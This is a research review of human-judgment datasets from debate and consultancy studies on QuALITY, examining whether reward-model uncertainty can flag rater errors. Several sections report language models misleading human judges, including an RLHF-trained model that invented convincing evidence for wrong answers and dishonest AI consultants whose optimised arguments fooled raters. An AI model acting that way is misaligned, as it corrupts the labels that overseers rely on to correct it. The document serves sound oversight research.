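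Another result seems to contradict this. Under the first incentive, judges who saw arguments were more often wrong at the strongest slider setting than judges who saw only quotes. But that setting paid best for anyone at least 70% sure, so an analyst who took it to mean near-certainty would count many moderately confident errors as highly confident ones. The second incentive separates the two better, because its strongest setting paid best only from 85%. A judge who was 72% sure had reason to choose the strongest setting under the first incentive but should have abstained under the second. Even under the second incentive, slider settings didn't depend only on how sure judges were. Several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive, or because they thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct.

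Parrish and colleagues also reviewed the arguments on four stories and found two broad classes of question. In the first, one option is false, and its defender has to take facts out of context or lie. In the second, the question asks for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story, and both options could be right, though one is better or more complete. A judge who gets an interpretive question wrong may have read everything relevant and disagreed with the validators.

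The paper does not mention releasing these judgments. That is a loss for research on reward-model uncertainty, because this is the only one of the four studies in which raters' pay for QuALITY questions depended on their stated confidence.

### Five minutes and a chat assistant

In Bowman and colleagues' trial, participants had five minutes to ask a language model anything they liked for help. The model had the story in its context and wasn't arguing for an assigned side. Participants chose among all four options and rated their confidence on five levels, from 25%, which amounts to guessing, to 100%.

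Four participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. They got 76.8% right with help and 48.6% without. The assistant alone got 59.2%, or 66.9% when the researchers sampled 20 chains of reasoning and used the one that scored best. Participants found it useful to ask the assistant for a quote and then check it in the story. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned a specific term they could search for. The assistant was less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or read too much into weak hints.

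Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the five levels. The error was 17 points without the assistant and 7 with it. Participants working alone averaged 38% confidence and 48.6% accuracy, which suggests they were underconfident. With the assistant, they averaged 75% confidence and 76.8% accuracy. A developer could use the assisted ratings as probabilities with little adjustment, at least on average.

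Raters who are well calibrated on average can still be confident in the answers they get wrong. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers by multiplying their stated probabilities, which raised accuracy with the assistant to 86%. The combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. About 11 of the 14 combined errors therefore had maximum confidence. Multiplying the probabilities treats the participants as independent sources of evidence, but all four had consulted the same assistant and could have believed the same false claim. Bowman and colleagues also saw individual participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

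Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant, who got 89% right without the assistant. They couldn't rule out cheating but thought this person was an unusually good speed-reader, for whom five minutes is hardly a restriction. The other four scored 48.6%, almost the same as the 48.2% that Pang and colleagues' readers scored on the same kind of question in 45 seconds. Including the fifth participant would have raised the average to about 57%. Pay may explain part of the similarity between the two studies, because Pang and colleagues gave their readers strong incentives to be accurate and Bowman and colleagues gave none. The result still fits the pilot by Parrish and colleagues, where doubling the time from 60 to 120 seconds made no real difference. Hurried readers may fail because they don't find the right part of the story, and an extra minute may do little to help.

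Participants saw the correct answer after each question, as in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. Bowman and colleagues allowed this so that participants could learn which strategies worked, and acknowledged that it removes a central difficulty of overseeing AI. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught participants much. Three of the four became more accurate in the second half of the assisted questions, but the average gain, which includes a parallel experiment on exam questions, was only 0.7%. When time ran out, the software submitted the option the participant had selected, so some labels may record a provisional choice.

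The paper's main text does not announce a release of the individual answers. The dataset would be small anyway, with 400 answers per condition, of which about 90 were wrong with the assistant and about 200 without it. That might be enough to test a reward model, but not to train one.

### Judging a model trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model more convincing when it is wrong. They first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate the answers and arguments of Michael and colleagues' debaters. They then trained reward models, used them in RLHF to improve the model's scores, and hired people to judge its output before and after RLHF.

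The 35 human raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes with the question, two options, the story, and the model's answer with an argument for it. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct on a five-level scale from 0% to 100% and gave a written reason. Wen and colleagues treated anything above 50% as approval, so a rater who answered "I'm not sure" counted as disagreeing with the model. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever their confidence, and the researchers caution against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

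For each of two reward models, raters judged answers to 250 questions. The language model got roughly 100 of each 250 wrong both before and after RLHF. On those questions, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose after RLHF from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The language model's accuracy hardly improved. Raters used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, so a drop in effort doesn't seem to explain the increase in approvals. After RLHF, more of them also approved wrong answers with 100% confidence.

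RLHF increased the number of confident errors. The raters' comments suggest this happened because the model trained with RLHF invented evidence more convincingly than the earlier version did and argued more consistently for one side. In one story, the question was whether beings called the Belphins are robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly chose aliens and supported that answer with selected passages. A rater saw that the earlier version's quote didn't rule out robots, but after RLHF, the rater thought that the argument "provides the evidence needed".

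When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, and raters were far less likely to approve its wrong answers. Its arguments were often unconvincing, so many raters chose "not sure." This makes it less likely that every kind of RLHF would have had the same effect on raters.

Wen and colleagues used the timed raters to measure the harm from training, but didn't train either reward model on their labels. The first reward model learned from 8,525 judgments collected by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had no time limit but never saw the story. It received the question, the options, the answer and the argument, and returned a score for that answer. The second learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit their own prompts and choose the better of two responses. Wen and colleagues didn't report how uncertain either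 reward model was, or whether it was less certain where its own raters had been wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and objected to the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Neither reward model received the story, so neither could check an answer against it. The language model received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o, a larger language model, compared the shortened and full versions and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by sounding convincing. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

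Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the second reward model's type of data. They gave both the reward model and the language model the full story, and switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model without the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally. They didn't repeat the human study or test the reward model trained on Khan and colleagues' judgments.

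*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defended leaving the story out. They wanted to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long text. But the reward model received less information than their own timed raters, who had the story and could check parts of it. It also received less than the judges who had supplied the labels for the first reward model. Those judges didn't have the story, but they had verified quotes and, in debates, an opposing argument.

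The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF leads to this behavior, but the 35 raters' labels are still useful as examples of errors people make when they read persuasive arguments. The higher accuracy with the full story shows that a reward model can use the text. But that reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena users, not from people who had misjudged QuALITY questions, so the result doesn't show what a reward model with the story would learn from wrong labels.

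Wen and colleagues published their code but don't say in the paper whether the release includes the raters' judgments and written reasons. The reasons would be particularly valuable because they are direct evidence of what a rater relied on.

### Why partial reading makes errors hard to attribute

When a blinded judge is wrong, an analyst can search the transcript for the quote that misled the judge, or see that the decisive evidence never came up. But none of the four time-limited studies reports which paragraphs its raters read. Bowman and colleagues collected chats that show what the assistant told a participant, but not what the participant then found in the story.

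A question from the second study by Parrish and colleagues shows how haste, a misleading argument and missing information could all lead to the same wrong label. An alien ship has trapped a group of people, and the judge must decide whether it mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters (correct) or to bounty hunters. One writer argued that masters who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters. The other replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge could check with a quick search. A judge who chose the bounty hunters may not have searched, or may have found no mention of them and decided that the story implied they were involved. The judge may also have missed the line where the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

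The share of raters who are wrong doesn't show which of these causes is responsible either. Suppose one sentence settles a question, and 60% of hurried raters find it and answer correctly. If the rest guess between two options, 80% of all raters are right. If the rest believe a false argument instead, only 60% are right. But 60% would also be right if only 20% found the sentence and everyone else guessed, so a 60/40 split can't show whether a false argument misled some raters or most of them were guessing.

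These causes affect a reward model's uncertainty differently. If 90% of raters find the decisive sentence and the rest guess, 95% are right and the entropy of their picks is 0.29 bits. If only 20% find it and the rest guess, 60% are right and the entropy is 0.97 bits. A reward model that could recognize which questions depend on a hard-to-find sentence would be less certain on the questions that raters often got wrong. But if 20% find the sentence and the other 80% believe a false argument, the entropy is 0.72 bits, even though most raters are wrong. The entropy would fall further if fewer raters found the sentence.

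Time-limited data may give a more favorable result than hidden-passage data. Different raters read different parts of a story, so their errors are less uniform than those of judges who all read the same transcript, and their disagreement appears as uncertainty in the reward model. Such a result would show that a reward model's uncertainty can reflect gaps in what its raters read, but not that it can reflect a mistake that a persuasive argument leads most of them to make.

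The reward model's input is also harder to choose. A developer can give the reward model the same transcript a blinded judge saw, but for a hurried rater, the full story is more than the rater read, and the question and arguments alone may be less. A disagreement between the reward model and the rater could come from the difference in their inputs.

The first study by Parrish and colleagues offers the best chance of separating the causes, because its story-only condition involves no persuasion. A researcher could compare a reward model trained on those picks with one trained on picks made with quotes and arguments. The quotes-only condition is a necessary control, since quotes also change which parts of the story workers read. Accuracy differed by only a few points between conditions, so even with about 13,000 picks, any effect of the arguments on uncertainty could be too small to detect.

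## Human debaters before blinded human judges

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges learned about a story only from the transcript of their session. Each participant could judge only one question per story, so they brought no knowledge of the story from an earlier session. The researchers ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023. People argued in 250 and GPT-4 in the other 163, and every judge was human. The published accuracies imply that judges picked the wrong answer in about 83 sessions.

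### From opening statements to a score

The researchers recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

At the start of a debate, the judge reads the question and the two possible answers and gives each answer a probability. Both debaters then write an opening statement of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes. The judge sees neither statement until both debaters have submitted, because the one defending the wrong answer often takes longer and the delay would reveal which answer is wrong. The judge replies with questions or comments, gives new probabilities that the debaters can see, and either asks for another round or ends the debate. In a consultancy, the single consultant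 gets twice these limits, 1,500 characters and 500 characters of quotes, so a round can contain as much text as in a debate.

When the judge stops, the final probabilities determine the judge's score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50/50 scores −1. Leaving aside the length penalty, a judge who is 99% sure scores −0.01 if right and −6.64 if wrong. Judges get the best average score by stating exactly what they believe. The length penalty is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should still ask for another round if it is likely to raise their confidence to 92%. A debater's score is the log of the probability the judge gives their answer, with no length penalty, so a debater who expects to lose has no reason to hurry.

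The university paid judges by the hour, so their scores counted only towards a leaderboard. Judges didn't always use the probabilities to state their beliefs carefully. In a debate about a people called the Uxen, the judge went from 75% to 99% on the correct answer, complaining that the debate had taken too long and that the emojis were annoying, "even if B's the honest debater". The printed transcript omits the emojis, so it would give a reward model no reason for the jump.

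### Accuracy in the four conditions

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Judges did better with two human debaters than with one human consultant, although consultants quoted more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% in debates). The difference in judges' performance was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancies in June and AI debaters in July, so the mix of judges differed between conditions. When they controlled for who was judging, the difference remained barely significant (p = 0.049).

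Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultants argued for the wrong answer, they account for about 19 of the 25 wrong picks. In the other six or so, the consultant defended the correct answer and the judge didn't believe it.

The pattern was reversed with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie is strong evidence of dishonesty, but a judge who never catches a lie can't be sure there isn't one. In one AI consultancy, based on "Out of the Iron Womb!", the question was why a murderer wanted to kill a character named Bo, and GPT-4 correctly argued that the story never reveals this. The judge stayed at 50/50 for four rounds, then put 99% on the wrong answer after the fifth because it seemed suspicious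 that GPT-4 gave evidence only when asked.

That error was as confident as any a skilled liar could produce, even though nobody had argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4 also gave judges little evidence, using less than half as many new quotes per round as people did. A reward model trained on all four conditions together would have to learn from opposite errors about consultants, because judges trusted dishonest people too much and honest AI too little.

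### How much a judge's confidence reveals

In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes the aim as a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes. To calculate the calibration errors in the table, Michael and colleagues sorted the judges' final picks by confidence into bins ten percentage points wide, then measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also looked at the probabilities judges gave during the sessions. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every condition.

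When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only four points more than their overall accuracy. Many judgments probably fall in this range, since judges reached 99% confidence in four of the five human debates that the paper prints as a random sample. If the range covers between half and two-thirds of the 154 debates, it contains 9 to 12 of the 24 errors. Using this cutoff to predict errors would then give an AUROC of just under 0.6. A finer scale might do somewhat better, but the judges' own doubt seems to be a weak guide to their mistakes, and a reward model that learned to reproduce that doubt perfectly would have the same weakness.

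Confident errors lowered the judges' scores so much that they would have done better by stating a single well-chosen probability every time. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, or about −0.8 without the length penalty, which is a loss of about 0.8 bits per debate. If they had made the same picks but always stated 84%, they would have lost 0.63 bits. In human consultancies, judges lost a little over 1 bit, compared with 0.83 bits if they had always stated 74%.

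This complicates training a reward model on the judges' probabilities instead of their picks. If judges say 99% when they should say 88%, the model learns to be too certain. A developer could first shrink the probabilities towards 50%, using some sessions with known answers to decide by how much. But this would change every 99% judgment by the same amount, so it couldn't separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

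### What went wrong in 49 human sessions

Michael and colleagues tagged each human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong with one or more causes. They report percentages, which are consistent with totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The main causes are listed below as counts.

| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |
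| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 5 | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 | 1 |
| Question had a false premise or a wrong answer | 3 | 1 |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 | 1 |
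| Honest side said something false and was caught | 2 | 1 |

Missing evidence was the most common problem. The first two rows together cover 18 of the 25 consultancy errors, with no overlap because a consultant is either honest or dishonest. In debates, the honest side left out something important in 11 of 24 cases. A reward model would need access to the story to find what was missing.

Errors from inattention differ because the argument the judge missed is in the transcript. If nine in ten judges notice such an argument, a reward model trained on their picks would give the correct answer a probability of about 90%. The tenth judge's error would then be an unlikely pick, not uncertainty in the model.

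Eight of the 24 wrong debates ended too soon, either after one round or right after the judge had changed sides. Michael and colleagues think requiring another round would easily fix this. Early endings are less useful as a warning sign for a reward model, because the error table covers only wrong sessions and so doesn't show how often a judge stopped early and was right. One of the five randomly sampled debates ended after a single round, with the judge 99% sure of the correct answer.

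The researchers assigned the tags using their own judgment, and they already knew the outcome of each debate. The tags also often overlap, with about 58 for the 24 debates in the full table, which includes a few rarer causes. When the honest side omits a quote, the judge stops early and the wrong answer sounds intuitive in the same debate, counting the tags can't show which of these decided the outcome.

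### Errors that belong to the answer key

Three of the 24 debates scored as wrong had a bad question, with either a false premise or a marked answer that was plainly wrong, compared with only one of the 25 consultancies scored as wrong. These numbers are small, but without them users of QuALITY would have to guess how often wrong results involved bad questions.

Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would agree with the answer key 92.5% of the time, and so disagree with it in about 12 of the 154 debates. That is half as many as the judges actually got wrong and four times as many as the researchers attributed to bad questions, which suggests a larger problem than they identified.

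Two things probably explain most of the gap. First, the estimate is based on the debaters' own ratings and treats every question they found arguable as a coin flip, while the error table uses the "bad question" tag only for clear failures. Two further debates were tagged as depending on slight differences in meaning, and one as having a correct answer that the story only implies. Second, the researchers asked judges which answer the question writer had marked as correct, rather than which answer was true. A judge who understands how question writers go wrong can choose the marked answer even when it is false, as happened with "Rx". The researchers therefore say that the true ceiling may be higher than 92.5%.

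Because of this instruction, a judge's pick is partly a guess about a question writer in 2021, and a reward model trained on such picks would learn some of the same guesswork. A user's vague question to an AI system has no marked answer, and Michael and colleagues point out that the right reading depends on who is asking and why.

The debaters' ratings offer a partial remedy. Dropping every question they rated as arguable or worse would make the answer key more reliable and remove about 13% of the data, or some 20 human debates. But judges should split on arguable questions, and a reward model should be least certain about them, so dropping them would also remove the errors that uncertainty is most likely to reveal. An analyst should therefore report results with and without these questions.

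Unanimous agreement among validators is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because about 59% of the questions came from QuALITY's training set, where only three people had to agree.

### A judge who was 99% sure

In "Stalemate in Space", Evelyn tries to infiltrate the compound of Perat, a viscount who can probe minds. The judge had to decide whether Perat manipulates Evelyn because he has seen her true consciousness (answer A), or trusts her because she has fooled him (answer B, the correct one).

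The quotes in the opening statements almost settled the question in B's favor. The debater for B quoted a line in which Perat had "accepted her at her own face value" because of her false memories. Even the debater for A quoted a passage in which Perat's probe examines "the artificial memories she supplied". But the judge thought that Perat's subordinate, not Perat, had been fooled, and leaned towards A at 65%.

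In the second round, the debater for A said that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father. The debater for B correctly replied that Evelyn could elude the probe, but also claimed that another woman had fired the shot. The judge moved to 75% on B and asked who the killer was. From then on, the debate was mostly about the shooting. After the third round, the judge was unsure whom to believe and put 67% on A. In the fourth, the debater for A argued that only Perat and Evelyn had been on the balcony, and the debater for B had no evidence of anyone else there. The judge ended the debate with 99% on A.

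Michael and colleagues say that the debater for B lost because the opponent exposed their lie about the story. They also found that judges usually decide strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which is sensible because the debater with the wrong answer has more reason to lie. In another printed debate, about "Jupiter's Joke", the debater for the correct answer had misread where some emeralds were hidden. The judge called this mistake a lie and put 90% on the wrong answer.

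A reward model trained on these picks would probably learn that a debater caught lying loses. It could detect that pattern in "Stalemate in Space" and correctly predict the judge's pick, giving A a high probability with low entropy. To disagree with the judge, it would have to give more weight to the first-round quotes, which answer the question, than to the shooting, which hardly matters. The transcript contains the text needed for this, but the training labels don't reward using it here.

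The reward model couldn't determine from the transcript alone who fired the gun. With the story, it could verify that the debater for A was right, but it could also detect the false memories. The passage could therefore strengthen the case for either answer, depending on whether the model had learned to reward the more truthful debater or the correct answer to the question. Ensemble disagreement could flag this item only if the members differed in which of the two they rewarded.

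The judge's running probabilities might also help identify unreliable verdicts. This judge changed sides twice before becoming nearly certain. A researcher could test whether such changes are a warning sign across all the debates, but would need to be careful about what to include in the reward model's input. The judge's last comment, that A's proof was better, reveals the pick, and the earlier comments and probabilities hint at it. If the input includes them, the model can predict the label without evaluating the arguments.

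### Reusing the data

Michael and colleagues released their code and a dataset for training machine-learning models in the GitHub repository julianmichael/debate. New York University's archive has a 19.4 MB copy, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023). The archive's standard notice reserves all rights unless otherwise indicated, so redistributing the transcripts may require permission.

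Based on average session lengths, judges stated about 1,450 probabilities after rounds of argument, in addition to their starting odds. A researcher can use these to follow how each round changed a judge's mind. This is unusually detailed, but the probabilities within a session depend on one another, and only about 83 final picks were wrong. Even without a formal sample-size calculation, that is plainly too few to train a reward model and then test it on separate errors. The data would serve better as a test set for a model trained on other judgments, such as those from Khan and colleagues' larger study with language models as debaters.

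The 154 human debates cover only about 107 questions on 54 stories, and some of the consultancies and AI sessions reuse those questions. If one session about "The Cool War" were in the training data and another in the test data, a reward model could learn the plot from the training session. A researcher should therefore keep all sessions about a story on the same side of the split, which leaves fewer independent test cases than test sessions.

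If some questions reliably misled judges and others didn't, outcomes across repeated sessions on the same question would vary less than outcomes overall. Michael and colleagues found no clear sign of this. In human debates, the variance of judge correctness was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall. This is weak evidence, because few questions had more than one session, but it suggests that errors depended more on how a session went than on the question. If so, a reward model given only the question and the options would have little basis for assigning lower confidence where judges erred.

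Some of the variation came from differences between judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, while the others made 24 errors in the remaining 118, about one in five. A model given each judge's identity could learn to predict more errors from some judges, but without that information it would treat the difference as noise.

Finally, the judges had more help from the answer key than real overseers would. They saw the correct answer after every session and met regularly with the rest of the group to discuss sessions that had gone wrong and share tricks. One trick was to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, because GPT-4 often gave away the right answer when it was arguing for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues wanted judges to learn quickly because they could collect only a limited number of debates and were interested in how debate works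 when everyone plays well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) builds on their setup with a trained, calibrated judge model.

The feedback is a drawback for a study of rater error because it corrects mistakes that a judge would otherwise repeat. Raters who never learn they were wrong might keep trusting the same kind of misleading quote for thousands of labels.

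## Model debaters before blinded human judges

Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were told the correct answers only during training, so they had no chance to unlearn a recurring mistake afterward. Language models did all the arguing, which let the researchers collect far more data than a study with human debaters can. Human judges gave 6,476 judgments, 953 of them in the final test phase.

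### Choosing judges without the answer key

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies vetted annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. For a week, the recruits practiced on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged 24 hard questions about stories without seeing the answers. The researchers removed the quarter who agreed least with the other judges, along with anyone whose written explanations they rated as poor, which left 21 people. They checked the judges' accuracy against the answer key only after making these cuts, and ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

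Agreement could stand in for accuracy because most judges were usually right. If most had believed the same false argument, the filter would have removed the judges who rejected it. Filtering by agreement also makes the remaining picks more uniform, so a reward model trained on them learns less uncertainty.

Judges divided their confidence between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, from 5% to 95%. They could not choose 50%, so their confidence in the answer they picked ranged from 55% to 95%. During training, judges saw a score that rewarded accurate probabilities, but many concluded that they should always claim the highest confidence. The researchers dropped the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated answers, and had them complete an online calibration game that took an hour or two.

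### Three rounds of model-written argument

In the test phase, judges answered 47 QuALITY-HARD questions, each about a different story. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultants. In each of the three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words and each consultant up to 300, so each transcript contained at most 900 words of argument. The quote checker ignored punctuation and capitalization, and highlighted verified quotes in green and others in yellow.

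The researchers also used a method called best-of-16 to make the arguments more persuasive. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy that could not see the story picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. In one debate, the debater had to show that a narrator distrusts Ildwar Gorb, an Earthman posing as an alien to get a job, rather than seeing him as a hero. The second copy gave one draft a 99.98% chance of winning and another 95.4%. Both numbers were high because each draft faced only a placeholder opponent that claimed to be right without giving reasons. The method never uses the answer key, so it improves false arguments as well as true ones.

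Debate and consultancy each had an interactive version and a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript. A consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, and GPT-4-Turbo did this in the static version. The software generated a new transcript for every judge, even when two judges had the same question in the same format.

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% without a transcript. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearly significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Judges in interactive debates could ask about whatever they were most unsure of, but this made no difference to their accuracy.

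Judges made 161 errors in the test phase, about 57 in debates and 104 in consultancies, based on the published error rates of 12% and 22%. The researchers read the transcript for every error and recorded its causes, often more than one. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, typically overlooking a line that would have settled the question. In 25% of them, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. In about five of the 161 cases, the judge's explanation supported one answer but the judge had accidentally clicked the other. An analyst could use the explanations to remove such mistakes before training a reward model.

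### Dropping the judgments that raters doubted

If a wrong label would do harm, a developer can discard judgments below some level of confidence. Khan and colleagues plot selective accuracy, which is the accuracy of the remaining judgments, against the share that remains. In static debates, a 75% confidence cutoff keeps 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those are right.

For every 100 static debates, judges made about 12 errors. The cutoff keeps 65 judgments with about 4 errors and drops 35 with about 8, so two-thirds of the errors were in the least confident third of the judgments. The cutoff also discards many correct labels, about 27 of the 35 it drops.

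This one cutoff predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.68. The same kind of estimate for judges of human debates was just under 0.6. Judges of model debates may have been better at recognizing when they might be wrong, perhaps because of the calibration training, but the two studies also differ in debaters, scales and cutoffs.

This sets a baseline for reward models. If the uncertainty of a reward model trained on these picks predicts the judges' errors with an AUROC of 0.68, the model may only have learned which transcripts leave people unsure. The judges already told the developer how sure they were, so the model's uncertainty would not help find errors among the collected labels. To help, it would need to separate right from wrong picks that the judges felt equally sure about.

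The standard is less strict for answers that nobody has rated. A reward model scores many such answers when it is used to train another model. Since no judge has stated any confidence in them, a good imitation of human doubt would be useful, though it would miss the errors that people make confidently.

### Comparing judgments at the same confidence

An analyst can test for added information by grouping judgments by stated confidence and comparing wrong with right picks only inside each group. Suppose that at confidence level b, judges made w_b wrong picks and r_b right ones. That gives w_b × r_b pairs of one wrong and one right pick. Let C_b be the number of pairs in which the reward model is more uncertain about the wrong pick, counting ties as half. Then

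within-band AUROC = (sum of C_b) / (sum of w_b × r_b)

In the example with 100 static debates, the low band has 8 wrong and 27 right picks, and the high band has 4 wrong and 61 right. A reward model that gave every low-band item one high uncertainty and every high-band item one low uncertainty would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.68. All 460 within-band pairs of a wrong and a right pick would be ties, so its within-band AUROC would be 0.5.

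Two confidence bands are too coarse for the real test. Someone who states 95% is more likely to be right than someone who states 75%, so a model could score above 0.5 within the high band just by imitating the finer differences in confidence. The analyst should use all nine levels from 55% to 95%.

Mixing formats would also distort the result. Khan and colleagues found that at every cutoff, judgments from debates were more accurate than those from consultancies. If the analyst pooled the two, a reward model could predict errors better just by detecting that only one expert is speaking, which marks a consultancy. Judges also differ in how they use the scale, so one person's 75% may be as reliable as another's 90%. Grouping the 953 judgments by judge (21), format (four) and confidence level (nine) would create 756 groups, so a regression is more practical. The analyst would predict errors from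 confidence, format and judge, then add the reward model's uncertainty and see whether predictions on held-out stories improve.

The test phase is small. The four formats had similar numbers of judgments, so static debates account for roughly 240, with about 29 errors. Even if we use only the two broad bands and treat every judgment as independent, the standard error of the within-band AUROC is about 0.06, so a true value of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5.

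Other judges' picks are a second baseline. Each question had four to eight judgments in each format. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six of them, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to 95–98%. Most errors in debates were therefore minority picks, which a developer could find by asking a few more people. Because every vote came from a different transcript, the researchers leave open whether combining votes mainly cancels judges' mistakes or debaters' mistakes. They could have separated the two by showing several judges the same transcript.

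### Honest and dishonest consultants on the same question

Each judge saw only one version of a question, because a judge who has already seen a question cannot judge it afresh. In consultancies, the software chose at random whether the consultant defended the right or the wrong answer. With about ten consultancies per question, most questions should have several of each kind, judged by different people. The consultancies are therefore a natural experiment on misleading evidence, since the question and options stay the same while the consultant's honesty varies at random.

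Judges were wrong about dishonest consultants much more often than about honest ones. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Since 22% of judgments were wrong and half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have believed at least 33% of the dishonest ones (2 × 0.22 × 0.74 = 0.33). By the same arithmetic, they disbelieved at most 11% of the honest ones.

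A reward model that receives only the question and the options makes the same prediction whether the consultant is honest or dishonest, so its uncertainty cannot reflect the consultant's honesty. If it also receives the transcript, it might learn to recognize signs of dishonesty, such as a consultant avoiding a direct question. If it did, and the two limits above were the actual rates, it would predict that judges believe honest consultants 89% of the time and dishonest ones 33% of the time, with entropies of 0.51 and 0.91 bits. The model would be less certain about the dishonest consultancies, where most errors occurred, and its uncertainty would detect judges' errors with an AUROC of about 0.65. Among dishonest consultancies, it would still be equally uncertain about judges who believed the lie and judges who didn't.

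An analyst could test this by comparing pairs of judges who answered the same question and believed their consultants with equal confidence, when one consultant was honest and the other wasn't. If the reward model were more uncertain in the dishonest case, that would suggest it had detected something in the transcript that the judge's confidence didn't reflect. The wording of the options alone could produce a small difference, because true answers sometimes sound more plausible than false ones. The analyst can measure that effect with a second reward model that never sees a transcript.

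The gap widened as the consultants became more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, choosing the best of more drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, so accuracy fell. The same optimization raised accuracy in debates. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so optimization had more room to improve arguments for false answers. It could also find deceptive approaches that the models otherwise rarely used.

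Evidence from human judges supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. In a later experiment with 519 judgments, people judged arguments from two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. As consultants, these models were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest consultants. Because the models and questions changed along with the number of drafts, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of optimization. Model judges had rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5, but people responded to the two almost identically. Drafts selected to convince GPT-4-Turbo may therefore be less persuasive to people than drafts selected to convince people.

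As persuasion improves, a reward model's uncertainty could eventually stop serving as a warning. In the hypothetical numbers below, the share of honest consultants whom judges believe stays at 95%, while dishonest consultants become more convincing. Entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty in a reward model's prediction of whether the judge sides with the consultant.

| Dishonest consultants believed | Judge accuracy | Entropy, honest consultant recognized | Entropy, dishonest consultant recognized | Entropy, model cannot tell which |
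|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A reward model becomes more certain as the labels get worse if it cannot tell honest from dishonest consultants. If it can, it gives a useful warning at first, but the warning disappears once judges believe both kinds equally often. When consultants convince every judge, the labels are completely predictable but right only half the time. Khan and colleagues add this 50% accuracy end point to their trend lines for consultancy.

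### Dependence on verified quotes

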